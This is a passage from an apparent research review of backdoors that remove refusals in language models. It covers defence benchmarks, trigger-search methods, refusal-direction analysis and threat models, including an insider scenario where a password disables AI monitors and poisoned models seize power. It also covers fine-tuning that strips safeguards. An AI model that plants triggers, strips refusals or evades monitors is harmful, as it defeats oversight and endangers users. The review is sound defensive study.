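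A fairer measure is the share of the trigger effect that a defence removes:

$$\text{share removed} = 1-\frac{T_1-U_1}{T_0-U_0}$$

CleanGen reduced the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger from 84.2% to 42.2%. Without the trigger, the ASR was 34.0% before the defence, and Li and colleagues did not report it with CleanGen running.

If CleanGen left the untriggered rate at 34%, it removed about 84% of the trigger effect. The share is smaller if its second model also made the suspect model refuse more often in general. It would be 58% if the untriggered rate fell to 21%, the benchmark's figure for the original Llama-2-7B, and 16%, the lowest possible value, if the model refused every untriggered request. A lower untriggered rate would be good for safety, but it would mean that the trigger still gave an attacker a large advantage.

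With the VPI trigger, CleanGen left an ASR of 35.4%, slightly below the undefended model's 38.4% without the trigger. CleanGen may therefore have lowered compliance in general, although a three-point difference could be chance. It did worst against CTBA, which puts three triggers in the same request, leaving an ASR of 53.5% compared with an untriggered rate of 27.3%. Even assuming that CleanGen did not change the untriggered rate, it removed only about half of the triggers' effect.

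On the same scale, CROW removed 96% of the trigger effect for forced refusal and none for refusal removal. CleanGen removed practically all of the effect for forced refusal and perhaps 84% for refusal removal. The large gap between the two targets is therefore real for CROW in this experiment, but for CleanGen it could be mostly due to their different floors.

### Testing the authors' explanations

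Li and colleagues' first explanation is that a forced refusal hardly varies. A defence can learn to suppress a fixed link between the trigger and one sentence, but refusal removal has no such link.

This fits the way CleanGen works. A second model would assign a very low probability to an apology as the reply to a simple factual question, so CleanGen can replace it from the first word. A harmful answer may be harder to stop once it has begun, because its later words follow naturally from the earlier ones and the second model may also assign them a high probability.

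But the explanation also implies a weakness in the measurement. Anything that disturbs the fixed sentence lowers the score for forced refusal, even if the model then fails to give a proper answer. According to Iwahana and colleagues, the benchmark counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack when it tests refusal removal. Garbled text would therefore count as a successful defence against forced refusal but as a successful attack for refusal removal.

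The temperature defence adjusts how randomly a model picks its next word. Li and colleagues searched for the best temperature and chose 3.0 against forced refusal and 0.5 against refusal removal. At 3.0 a model often writes near-nonsense, which would stop it from repeating a fixed apology but would not restore useful answers.

The benchmark's quality check would not reveal this. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, and all ten perplexity scores for the temperature defence match those with no defence. The check seems to measure the unchanged model instead of the text generated at the new temperature. It did detect damage from pruning, which raised perplexity from about 7.4 to 11.3 in the refusal-removal models.

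In the corrected table, clean fine-tuning changed the average ASR by less than half a point. There is therefore no increase to attribute to the other possible cause, which is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

A simpler reason for the failure is the choice of training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Such examples directly correct a model that wrongly refuses ordinary requests, but they include no refusals of harmful ones. The amount of data may also matter, since Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a refusal-removing backdoor with 100,000 harmless examples. The original CROW paper reported results for sentiment steering, forced refusal and code injection, but not for refusal removal.

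### Forced refusals that only change their wording

A 2026 reproduction of two other removal methods measured how misleading a search for one exact sentence can be. The trigger made Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B give a fixed apology to ordinary requests. One method switched off attention heads (the components that carry information between words) that seemed to take part in the backdoor. The other subtracted a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's internal state.

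With 32 attention heads switched off, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of 256 triggered requests, as judged by a language model. The usual measure counts only the exact apology, which fell from nearly 100% of answers to about 65%, so the method appeared to remove about a third of the backdoor. In 58 cases, Llama-2 had only changed the apology from the singular to the plural.

The subtraction method appeared to remove 95% of the backdoor from Llama-2 and 75% from Qwen. The reproduction then compared the share of good answers with the share the model normally gives. By that standard, the method had removed 46% of the backdoor from Llama-2 and 28% from Qwen. The best layer for the subtraction also depended on the measure. In Llama-2, subtracting the pattern at layer 20 gave the fewest exact apologies, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

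The reproduction did not test CleanGen or CROW, so these results do not show that either failed in the same way. But they do mean that a forced-refusal score of 0.09% is weak evidence that a defence has fixed the model, unless someone has also checked that the model answers the question.

### The same defences with other data and models

Zhang, Sun and colleagues got much better results against refusal removal. On Llama-3.1-8B, realignment cut the ASR of a standard fine-tuned backdoor from 95.2% to 0.0%, BEEAR to 0.5% and CROW to 7.2%. Iwahana and colleagues tested the same three defences on the same model in BackdoorLLM's set-up and found them much less reliable. The table compares the results for simple triggers, using the benchmark's BadNets attack to represent Li and colleagues' experiments.

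| | Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang, Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang, Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger, no defence | 35.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| With trigger, no defence | 87.9% | 83.8% | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | – | – | – |
| Realignment | – | 57.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| CROW | 81.8% | 75.8% | 7.2% | 76.4% |
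| BEEAR | – | 8.1% | 0.5% | 58.7% |
| Pruning | 88.9% | 74.7% | 74.0% | 21.6% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 85.9% | 82.8% | 97.1% | 64.9% |

The two 2026 studies judged compliance differently, which may explain their conflicting results. Iwahana and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues had a language model look for detailed harmful content. The phrase search may have counted some useless triggered answers as successes, but it does not miscount refusals in general, since it found only 3% compliance without the trigger after realignment. Differences in untriggered compliance before the defences were applied cannot explain the conflict, because both studies started with models that rarely complied without the trigger.

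The data used in the defences may explain more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave CROW 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, so their version is partly a form of realignment. Li and colleagues don't specify the data they used for CROW, and neither do Iwahana and colleagues, who followed the benchmark's version. For realignment, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used 300 examples that they describe only as clean instruction data, so the share of refusals among them is unclear.

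Even with the same data, CROW left 76.4% on Qwen. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used a learning rate more than 100 times lower for CROW and BEEAR on Qwen than on Llama, to avoid damaging the model. This could be why both defences did so much worse on Qwen. "Pruning" also covers three different treatments. Li and colleagues removed half of the model's weights, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues removed a fifth. Iwahana and colleagues removed half of the small add-on that contained the backdoor, or about 0.15% of all the weights.

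A defence that achieves a low ASR can also make the model much less helpful. In Iwahana and colleagues' test, BEEAR's ASR was 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, so the model had probably begun to refuse ordinary requests as well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not report how helpful the standard backdoored model remained after realignment. Its ASR was 0.0%, so it had stopped complying, but a model that refused everything would get the same score.

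No defence worked against every attack. On Qwen, realignment nearly eliminated the standard backdoor, but an older attack with a longer trigger still succeeded 97.1% of the time. After BEEAR, the success rates were 58.7% for the standard backdoor and 7.7% for the older attack. On the Sleeper Agents reproduction, the success rate was 92.0% after realignment and 0.0% after BEEAR. A defender who does not know how the attacker planted the backdoor therefore cannot safely choose between the two defences. An attack that Zhang, Sun and colleagues designed to persist kept most of its success under all of these defences at their standard settings.

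Some defences screen inputs instead of changing the model. One, BEAT, joins each incoming prompt to a known harmful request and checks whether the model's response to that request changes. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues set it to wrongly flag 5% of clean inputs, it detected 98% of triggered inputs for the Sleeper Agents model and all of them for Rando and Tramèr's. It detected only 22% of those for the standard backdoor on Llama and 1% on Qwen. Li and colleagues' seventh defence, which asked GPT-4 to spot prompts containing a trigger, did poorly on forced refusal, which is unsurprising because the rest of such a prompt is an ordinary question.

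### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

Iwahana and colleagues propose a defence that starts by planting a second backdoor. The defender chooses a "dummy trigger" and fine-tunes the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain it and refuse those without a trigger. The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. If both backdoors depend on the same internal mechanism, removing the defender's backdoor should also weaken the attacker's.

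To check whether they do, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's internal state at each layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of requests $D$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the internal state for request $x$ at that layer. They then compared the changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

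The defence worked well. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for three kinds of unknown trigger in Llama-3.1-8B when the defender receives a model that already contains the backdoor.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Realignment | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

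On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the same procedure left no more than about 3%. Helpfulness held up on Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 on Mistral. These figures come from single training runs.

The comparison with realignment suggests why the dummy trigger helps. A well-made backdoored model already refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, so training it on more of those refusals changes little. Training it to refuse when a working trigger is present corrects the behavior that the unknown backdoor relies on.

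The defence may have worked partly because the unknown random-string backdoor had already partly spread to other odd strings. Before the defence, the model with this backdoor complied with 33% of harmful requests that contained the dummy word, compared with 5% of plain ones. Training against one odd string would therefore naturally weaken the backdoor. This can't explain the result for the Shakespearean trigger, where the dummy word produced only 9% compliance beforehand and the defence still cut the ASR from 93% to 7%.

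The method's main limitation is that the defender has to guess the target behavior. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected a refusal-removing backdoor. They suggest that a defender could plant and remove several dummy backdoors with different targets, though this would take more work. For refusal removal, the defender also needs a set of harmful answers to train on. The study does not include an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

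### Which target is harder to suppress

Contrary to BackdoorLLM, Mahmoud and colleagues found forced refusal harder to suppress than refusal removal. They looked for internal features that several kinds of backdoor share, then suppressed those features while a model trained on poisoned data, to keep a backdoor from forming. This reduced the ASR for refusal removal in Qwen3-8B from 95.00% to 3.03%. They attribute the greater difficulty with forced refusal to its overlap with the model's ordinary safety behavior.

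The comparison slightly favors refusal removal, because Mahmoud and colleagues used that backdoor, and not forced refusal, to choose the shared features. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the rates for two other backdoors they didn't use to choose the features still fell, from 89% to 2% for dangerous advice and from 100% to 9% for sentiment misclassification.

Their experiments on finished models gave less clear results. As described above, suppressing one feature worked slightly better on forced refusal than on refusal removal. Suppressing either of two other features reduced the success of refusal removal by 98%, but reduced that of forced refusal by only 44% for one feature and 0% for the other. How hard a target is to suppress seems to depend heavily on which part of the model the defence acts on.

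Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, also had the most trouble with forced refusal, but they compared it with steering and code injection and did not test refusal removal. Their method, weight orthogonalization, is for defenders who have already found the trigger. It estimates the direction $b$ in the model's internal state that separates triggered from untriggered responses, then edits the weights $W$ so that a layer can no longer add anything along that direction.

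The difficulty is that $b$ overlaps with the directions involved in refusing. Kim and colleagues collected four of those directions in a matrix $R$ and subtracted only along the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b$$

The edited weights $W'$ produce no output along $b$ and the same output as before along the four refusal directions. A further correction deals with the small shifts that edits to earlier layers cause in later ones.

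In a test on a steering backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, removing $b$ without protecting refusal raised the model's rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full method, which includes the protection.

Against forced refusal with two triggers, the method left ASRs of 0% and 6.5% on Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen3-4B. Most of the competing defences left forced refusal near 100%, whereas in BackdoorLLM even clean fine-tuning had cut it to 38%. CROW's average ASR over all six attacks was 5% on Gemma but 63% on Qwen. On Gemma, it also reduced the model's general ability by about 15% and raised harmful responses by 20 points.

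The most effective remedy for forced refusal in that study was to train the models to answer ordinary requests normally when they contained the known trigger. This cut the ASR to 0.5%, but it raised the models' compliance with harmful requests by 12 to 19 percentage points. That result gives some support to Li and colleagues' warning that fine-tuning can erode safety training, although their own corrected results do not show such erosion.

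## Searching for triggers and examining the model's internal refusal signal

Most of the defences above try to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. An auditor checking whether someone has tampered with a model needs to find the trigger or a trace of the poisoning inside the model.

Backdoors that remove refusals are unusually hard to audit for because ordinary prompt jailbreaks have the same effect. A word that makes a model refuse to tell jokes is plainly abnormal, but almost every chat model has some inputs that defeat its refusals. When a search finds such an input, it may be the planted trigger, a jailbreak that would have worked without any poisoning, or a string that nobody planted but that still activates the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also responded to substitute trigger words that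 were not in the poisoned data.

Comparing the suspect model with an unpoisoned one provides only limited evidence of a backdoor. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models with the same training have different weaknesses, so a string that works only on the suspect model may not have been planted.

### The 2024 trigger-finding competition

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest to find universal triggers for refusal removal. They used Rando and Tramèr's attack on human rankings to plant a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2-7B. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the rankings, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr needed.

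For each model, entrants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens meant to make the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. The string could not contain instructions or make the model repeat one harmful sentence. The organizers tried each string on about 2,300 private questions and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. The entry with the lowest sum of average scores across the five models won.

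The models' scores totalled 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. Among the 12 valid entries, the winning team, TML, reached −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the no-string total to the planted-trigger total. Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7 (84%), and team Cod came third with −20.4 (65%). The table gives the average scores for each model, with those for random strings taken from a separate set of 500 questions.

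| Model | No added string | Random strings | Planted trigger | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

Some entries recovered all or part of a planted trigger. Mitka found the fourth model's trigger exactly and the fifth's except for a final exclamation mark. For the second model, TML's and Mitka's strings both contained part of the trigger's unusual punctuation.

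Other entries scored well without resembling the trigger. For the first model, six teams submitted different strings that each achieved more than half of the trigger's effect. On the fourth model, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. Rando and colleagues call this the only entry to beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows another team's string for the same model at −6.0, which also beats the trigger. An auditor who assumed that the most harmful string was the planted one would have been wrong about this model.

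We cannot tell from the competition whether TML's string activated the backdoor or worked as an ordinary prompt jailbreak, because all five models were poisoned and none was clean for comparison. Even random strings lowered every model's safety score.

### How the entrants searched

All five models came from the same original, and the two best entries exploited this. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and training shifts these numbers most for tokens that appear unusually often. A trigger's tokens appear often in one model's training data but not in the others', so their numbers should differ between models.

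TML used these differences to narrow about 32,000 possible tokens to 480 for the first model and to between 33 and 62 for four others. The team then randomly replaced one token at a time and kept each change that made the answers more harmful. For the first and fourth models, it also used gradients, which estimate how swapping a token would change the probability of the model's usual refusal. The gradient method produced the string that outperformed the planted trigger.

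Mitka searched for the best order of the tokens that had changed most, and guessed the rest of some partial English words after the organizers hinted that some triggers were readable. Cod repeatedly altered and recombined its best strings to make harmful answers more likely.

Someone auditing a single downloaded model would not have four sibling models to compare it with, or know in advance that it contained a backdoor. Rando and colleagues therefore list methods that need no comparison model as a priority for research. They also note that no entry relied only on studying the models' internal workings.

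### A suite of backdoored models with fewer clues

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor less information. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which target behavior to look for, but has no training data or unpoisoned version of the model, and does not know whether the model is poisoned. In a forum post on the same project, they argue that the auditor must know the target behavior because models have countless harmless trigger-like responses. For instance, an instruction to reply in Spanish reliably changes a model's behavior.

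The suite from the earlier discussion of benchmark tables has about 800 backdoored models built from six original models. Refusal removal is one of its four target behaviors. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the strongest refusal-removing backdoor for each original model, with the trigger effect calculated by subtraction.

| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Trigger effect |
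|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 11% | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 13% | 9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 1% | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 23% | 59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 45% | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 0% | 40 |

The backdoors were highly effective in only about half of the refusal-removal models, although Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoors in the suite as highly effective. The harmful training requests came from BeaverTails, and the backdoors that worked also worked on requests from the three unseen collections, StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench.

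The simplest search method was to try candidates one by one. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by ASR. Across all four target behaviors, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. For refusal removal, the trigger came first in Llama-3.1-8B (97% ASR) and OLMo-3-7B (87%).

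However, many unplanted tokens also worked in Llama-3.1-8B. Their median ASR was 53%, so about 12,000 of them each defeated refusals on more than half of the requests. Some of these successes may be useless answers, because the scan checked for refusals and did not judge how harmful the answers were. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th. This is better than the middling rank mentioned earlier, which came from the forum post's smaller set of candidates, but an auditor would still have had to explain the 344 tokens ranked above it. The backdoor in that model hardly worked, so its trigger had little chance of standing out.

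The test was also easier than a real search because the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor can try every token in a model's vocabulary one at a time, but the competition's 32,000-token vocabulary allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token strings.

Some strings that had not been planted as triggers still activated the backdoor because they were close in meaning to the real trigger. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger was a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also removed refusals, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general, so it makes little sense to search for one exact trigger in this case.

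Hughes and colleagues also tried searches that use gradients to build a string step by step, making an agreeable answer more likely. These searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks. This is expected, because the method looks for any string that produces agreement, and the planted trigger is only one of many.

In the suite, models with refusal-removing backdoors tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, than models given the same fine-tuning without poisoned data. A low score is therefore a possible sign of tampering that can be checked without finding the trigger. But the auditor in this scenario has no unpoisoned version of the model for comparison, so it would be hard to know whether a particular score was too low.

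### The refusal direction and projection

Another approach is to look for signs of tampering in the model's internal state. At each layer, that state is a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average these over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, usually at the last token of the prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

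Here $\lVert r\rVert$ is the length of $r$, which is the distance between the averages, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The projection of a request with activations $h$ is $h\cdot\hat r$, which measures how far the request lies along the refusal direction. A higher projection usually goes with a stronger tendency to refuse.

This example uses two numbers, though real models use thousands. Suppose the average activations are (4, 6) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is then (3, 4), and dividing it by its size, 5, gives the scaled direction (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activations (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If adding a trigger changes the activations to (3, 4), the projection falls to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, compared with 2.2 for the average harmless request.

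Erasing this direction removed refusals in the single-direction experiments described earlier, so a backdoor might work by lowering the projection onto it.

### Scanning for triggers by curvature

Hughes and colleagues first changed the gradient search to also reward strings that lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. The search then found strings that were better at defeating refusals, but it still recovered none of the planted triggers. A lower projection evidently does not distinguish a planted trigger from other strings that defeat refusals.

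They then tried a measure based on curvature. Let $B$ be the projection for an input $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$. The measure starts from a second derivative:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without it})}$$

$M$ describes how small changes to the input alter the projection's sensitivity to the weights, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest such effect. If $\sigma_1$ is 10 for a plain request and 2 with a candidate string added, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expected a prompt jailbreak to lower the refusal signal but leave it dependent on much the same weights. They expected a planted trigger to bypass those weights, making the ratio low.

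In the forum post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining this measure with the projection recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison gives the curvature method an advantage, because it only has to rank a list of candidates that includes the trigger, while the gradient searches have to construct a string. The simple look-up also ranked a list, and it put the planted trigger first in half of its tests. Those may not have been the same tests, but the 42% figure is not evidence that curvature finds triggers better than trying each candidate does.

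Curvature may be more useful for sorting the results of another search. Hughes and colleagues found that a cut-off on the ratio removed most of the unplanted tokens with a high ASR while keeping nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence is preliminary, because their graph shows only each model's average for the planted triggers, and the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another. The Trump and Obama names had very low ratios, between 0.14 and 0.22, so curvature may identify strings that work through the backdoor, whether or not anyone planted them.

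### What poisoning changes and what the trigger changes

Hughes and colleagues compared the size of the refusal direction, layer by layer, in poisoned models and in models fine-tuned the same way without poison. The size was almost the same in most cases and slightly smaller in the middle layers of three of the six models. They concluded that the difference was too small to use for detecting backdoors, and that refusal-removing backdoors seem unrelated to the refusal direction.

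By contrast, the trigger in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, from October 2026, weakens the refusal signal. The researchers built 100 pairs of conversations with a backdoored Llama-2-7B. Both conversations in a pair ended with the same harmful request and differed only in one word of the model's earlier answers, which was either the trigger or a neutral substitute. In the final layer, the trigger lowered the average projection from 71.04 to 67.89, and the projection fell in 95 of the 100 pairs.

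Both results can be true because they measure different things. The size of the refusal direction comes from average activations on harmful and harmless requests without the trigger. The October study measured how far the trigger moved individual requests along that direction. In the numerical example, the trigger lowered one request's projection from 7 to 5, but the size of the direction stayed at 5 because neither average changed.

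A well-made backdoor should leave the size of the refusal direction nearly unchanged, because the model must still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the trigger is absent. The result from the suite is therefore good evidence against using that size to detect poisoning. However, the measurement involved no triggered inputs, so it does not rule out a link between triggers and the refusal direction.

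Another experiment in the suite suggests that poisoning changes the model's internal state even without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors while penalizing changes to the model's activations and outputs on untriggered inputs. In eight attempts at refusal removal, the average triggered ASR was about 9%, compared with about 39% without the penalty. They suggest that the penalty conflicts with the internal changes needed to disable refusal. However, part of the failure occurred because the training badly damaged the general abilities of the 8-billion-parameter model.

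The October result is statistically very strong, but the fall of 3.15 is only about 4% of the original projection. Without the projections of harmless requests, it is hard to tell whether the trigger moved the harmful requests most of the way towards looking harmless or hardly at all. The comparison also lacks an unpoisoned model. If the same word change lowered the projection in that model too, some of the effect would come from the word's ordinary meaning rather than the backdoor.

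### Whether triggers and prompt jailbreaks work the same way

Prompt jailbreaks can also lower the refusal signal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that they made a model's activations align less closely with the refusal direction. This similarity to backdoor attacks is loose, since many different internal changes could lower the same signal.

Prompt jailbreaks also differ in how much they weaken the refusal signal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) studied models trained to use several directions at once to refuse. The automated jailbreak method GCG weakened all five measured directions by 10–15%. Two others, AutoDAN and PAIR, weakened the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%.

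*HARC* (2026) measured the model's recognition of harm separately from its tendency to refuse. While the model read the prompt, the role-play jailbreak DAN suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR suppressed only the harm signal, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both. The usual refusal direction can mix the two signals because researchers compute it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. A lower projection onto that direction could therefore mean that the model no longer recognizes the request as harmful, or that it does but has a weaker tendency to refuse.

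Refusal-removing triggers may resemble CodeAttack most closely. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger made the activations for harmful requests very similar to those for harmless ones, as CodeAttack did in *HARC*. But these were separate experiments, and different mechanisms can produce similar activations.

The curvature results are the main evidence for Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that backdoors and jailbreaks work differently. However, most of the "jailbreaks" in that comparison were tokens that had not been planted as triggers but happened to prevent refusals in models already weakened by poisoning. They may not represent the prompt jailbreaks people use against unpoisoned models.

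A single direction may also miss much of what a trigger does. Kim and colleagues found that the internal directions of backdoors overlapped with refusal mostly outside the main refusal direction, although they did not test refusal removal. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusal depends partly on that reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed one such model's activations away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The model complied with 39% when they kept its original reasoning, and with 94% when they let it write new reasoning under the same push. With the new reasoning but no push, it complied with 48%. A trigger could act partly through the written reasoning, and a projection measured at the end of the prompt would miss that effect.

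### What correlation cannot show

The matched pairs in *The Model Plants the Trigger* are good evidence that changing the word lowered the projection, because nothing else in the conversation changed. They do not show that the lower projection caused the model to comply, since the trigger might cause compliance by another route and lower the projection as a side effect. This is a particular concern in the final layer, where nearly all of the processing is done and the activations may reflect a decision already made. The researchers also did not generate answers for these pairs, so they could not check whether the requests with the largest falls in projection were the ones the model answered.

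Testing whether the projection affects refusal requires changing it directly. Researchers could add the trigger, restore the projection to its original value, and see whether the model refuses again. They could also lower the projection by the same 3 points without the trigger and see whether the model complies. If both happened, the projection would very probably be part of how the backdoor works. The closest existing evidence is Mahmoud and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that suppressing one internal feature largely disabled refusal removal in Qwen3-8B.

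*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) did intervene directly, but for a different target behavior. It studied models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output language. By copying activations from one run of the model into another, the researchers identified the attention heads that process the trigger and those that normally encode the output language. Judging from the reported overlap scores, the top ten heads for each function had between three and six in common. The trigger thus used components that the model already had for choosing a language.

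A similar experiment could test whether restoring the same components blocks both a refusal-removing trigger and several prompt jailbreaks in the same model. None of these studies did this. On the evidence so far, both kinds of attack can weaken signals associated with refusal, but they may do so through a shared mechanism or several different ones.

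## Whether a triggered jailbreak is a greater concern than a prompt jailbreak

Whether a triggered jailbreak is more worrying than a prompt jailbreak depends on the model and on who wants the harmful answer. The two differ in who can use them and how much effort they take, whether or not they weaken refusals in the same way. A trigger is easy to use but hard to install. A prompt jailbreak needs no installation, but someone has to find it, which has become difficult on some models.

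### What a secret trigger offers

Rando and Tramèr argue for taking triggers seriously by comparing them to the "sudo" command. In 2023, people found prompt jailbreaks by hand or, if they had a model's weights, by automated optimization. Someone with a universal trigger can skip that search and add the same short string to every harmful request.

Skipping the search also makes the attacker harder to notice. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI points out that people who repeatedly try to break a model may attract enough attention for security staff to catch them. Someone who already knows a reliable trigger sends few failed requests.

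A trigger is also likely to stay secret longer than a prompt jailbreak. A prompt jailbreak exploits a weakness that anyone might find, including the developer's testers, who can then train the model to resist it. A trigger can be an arbitrary string, so testers would have to guess it. Access to the weights may help, since *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that fine-tuned weights can reveal a trigger. But attempts to recover refusal-removing triggers have often failed.

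Defences designed for prompt jailbreaks may do little against a trigger. Guo and colleagues tested two such defences, RPO and Self-Reminder, which add protective text to the prompt. A backdoor planted in Qwen2.5-3B by ordinary fine-tuning succeeded about 79% of the time with no defence, 77.5% with RPO and 68% with Self-Reminder. The undefended figure may cover a different mix of requests, so these small differences are approximate.

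### Insiders and secret loyalties

Forethought describes three attacks that an insider, a foreign power or a misaligned AI system might carry out by poisoning training data. Two of them create secret loyalties, where the model pursues a hidden goal all the time in one attack and only after seeing a password in the other. The third is refusal removal, in which a password makes the model drop its guardrails and follow the instructions that come next.

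Forethought calls refusal removal "a lot less worrying" than secret loyalties, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. In its scenario, refusal removal leads to catastrophe only through a secret loyalty. An insider uses the compliant model to slip poisoned data into the training of later models, which become secretly loyal and eventually seize power. Forethought's most serious warnings are therefore about secretly loyal models and aren't evidence that a refusal-removing trigger would be catastrophic by itself. The account comes from a research note that Forethought describes as rough. Forethought says the attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

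One part of the scenario does concern refusal removal directly. Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, and an insider's password might also work on the monitors that would otherwise report the attack. In the most extreme case, one copy of the model would pass the password to the next. A prompt jailbreak could spread this way too, but it would have to work on each model it reached, regardless of the surrounding text. The password would be more likely to work on each model if they all shared the same poisoned training.

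An insider may have simpler options, though. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that frontier companies could not reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another. It thought this was probably the easiest route to a secretly loyal model, and the same may be true of a model without refusals. But a substitute that complied with every user would soon attract attention, which a trigger avoids by limiting when the model complies.

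### What it takes to get one

Anyone who can send a message can try a prompt jailbreak, but planting a trigger requires access to the training data, the training procedure or the weights. Rando and Tramèr's attacker, for example, had to be an annotator who controlled about 5% of the rankings. The backdoor must also survive any later training.

Many people with enough access to plant a trigger don't need one. Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals directly, by further training or by erasing the refusal direction. Bowen and colleagues showed that even customers of a hosted model could sometimes do this. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT models on datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. OpenAI's moderation system disabled the resulting versions of GPT-4o, but after slightly modifying the harmful data, the team obtained a version that gave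 high-quality answers to nearly any harmful request.

That attack needed no trigger because nobody else was using the fine-tuned copy. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI may have tightened its checks since. The experiments still illustrate why hiding the behavior matters only when the attacker has to share the model with other people.

A trigger also becomes much less useful to an attacker once a defender discovers it, because the defender can block the string or train the model to refuse when it appears. Blocking one wording of a prompt jailbreak is less effective, since a slightly different wording may still work.

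Filtering has limits, however. A company could hardly block every politician's name that set off the Joe Biden trigger in Hughes and colleagues' suite. Filtering also requires someone to control what reaches the model. If the trigger for a popular open model became public, anyone could use it on any copy run without a filter.

### How hard prompt jailbreaks have become

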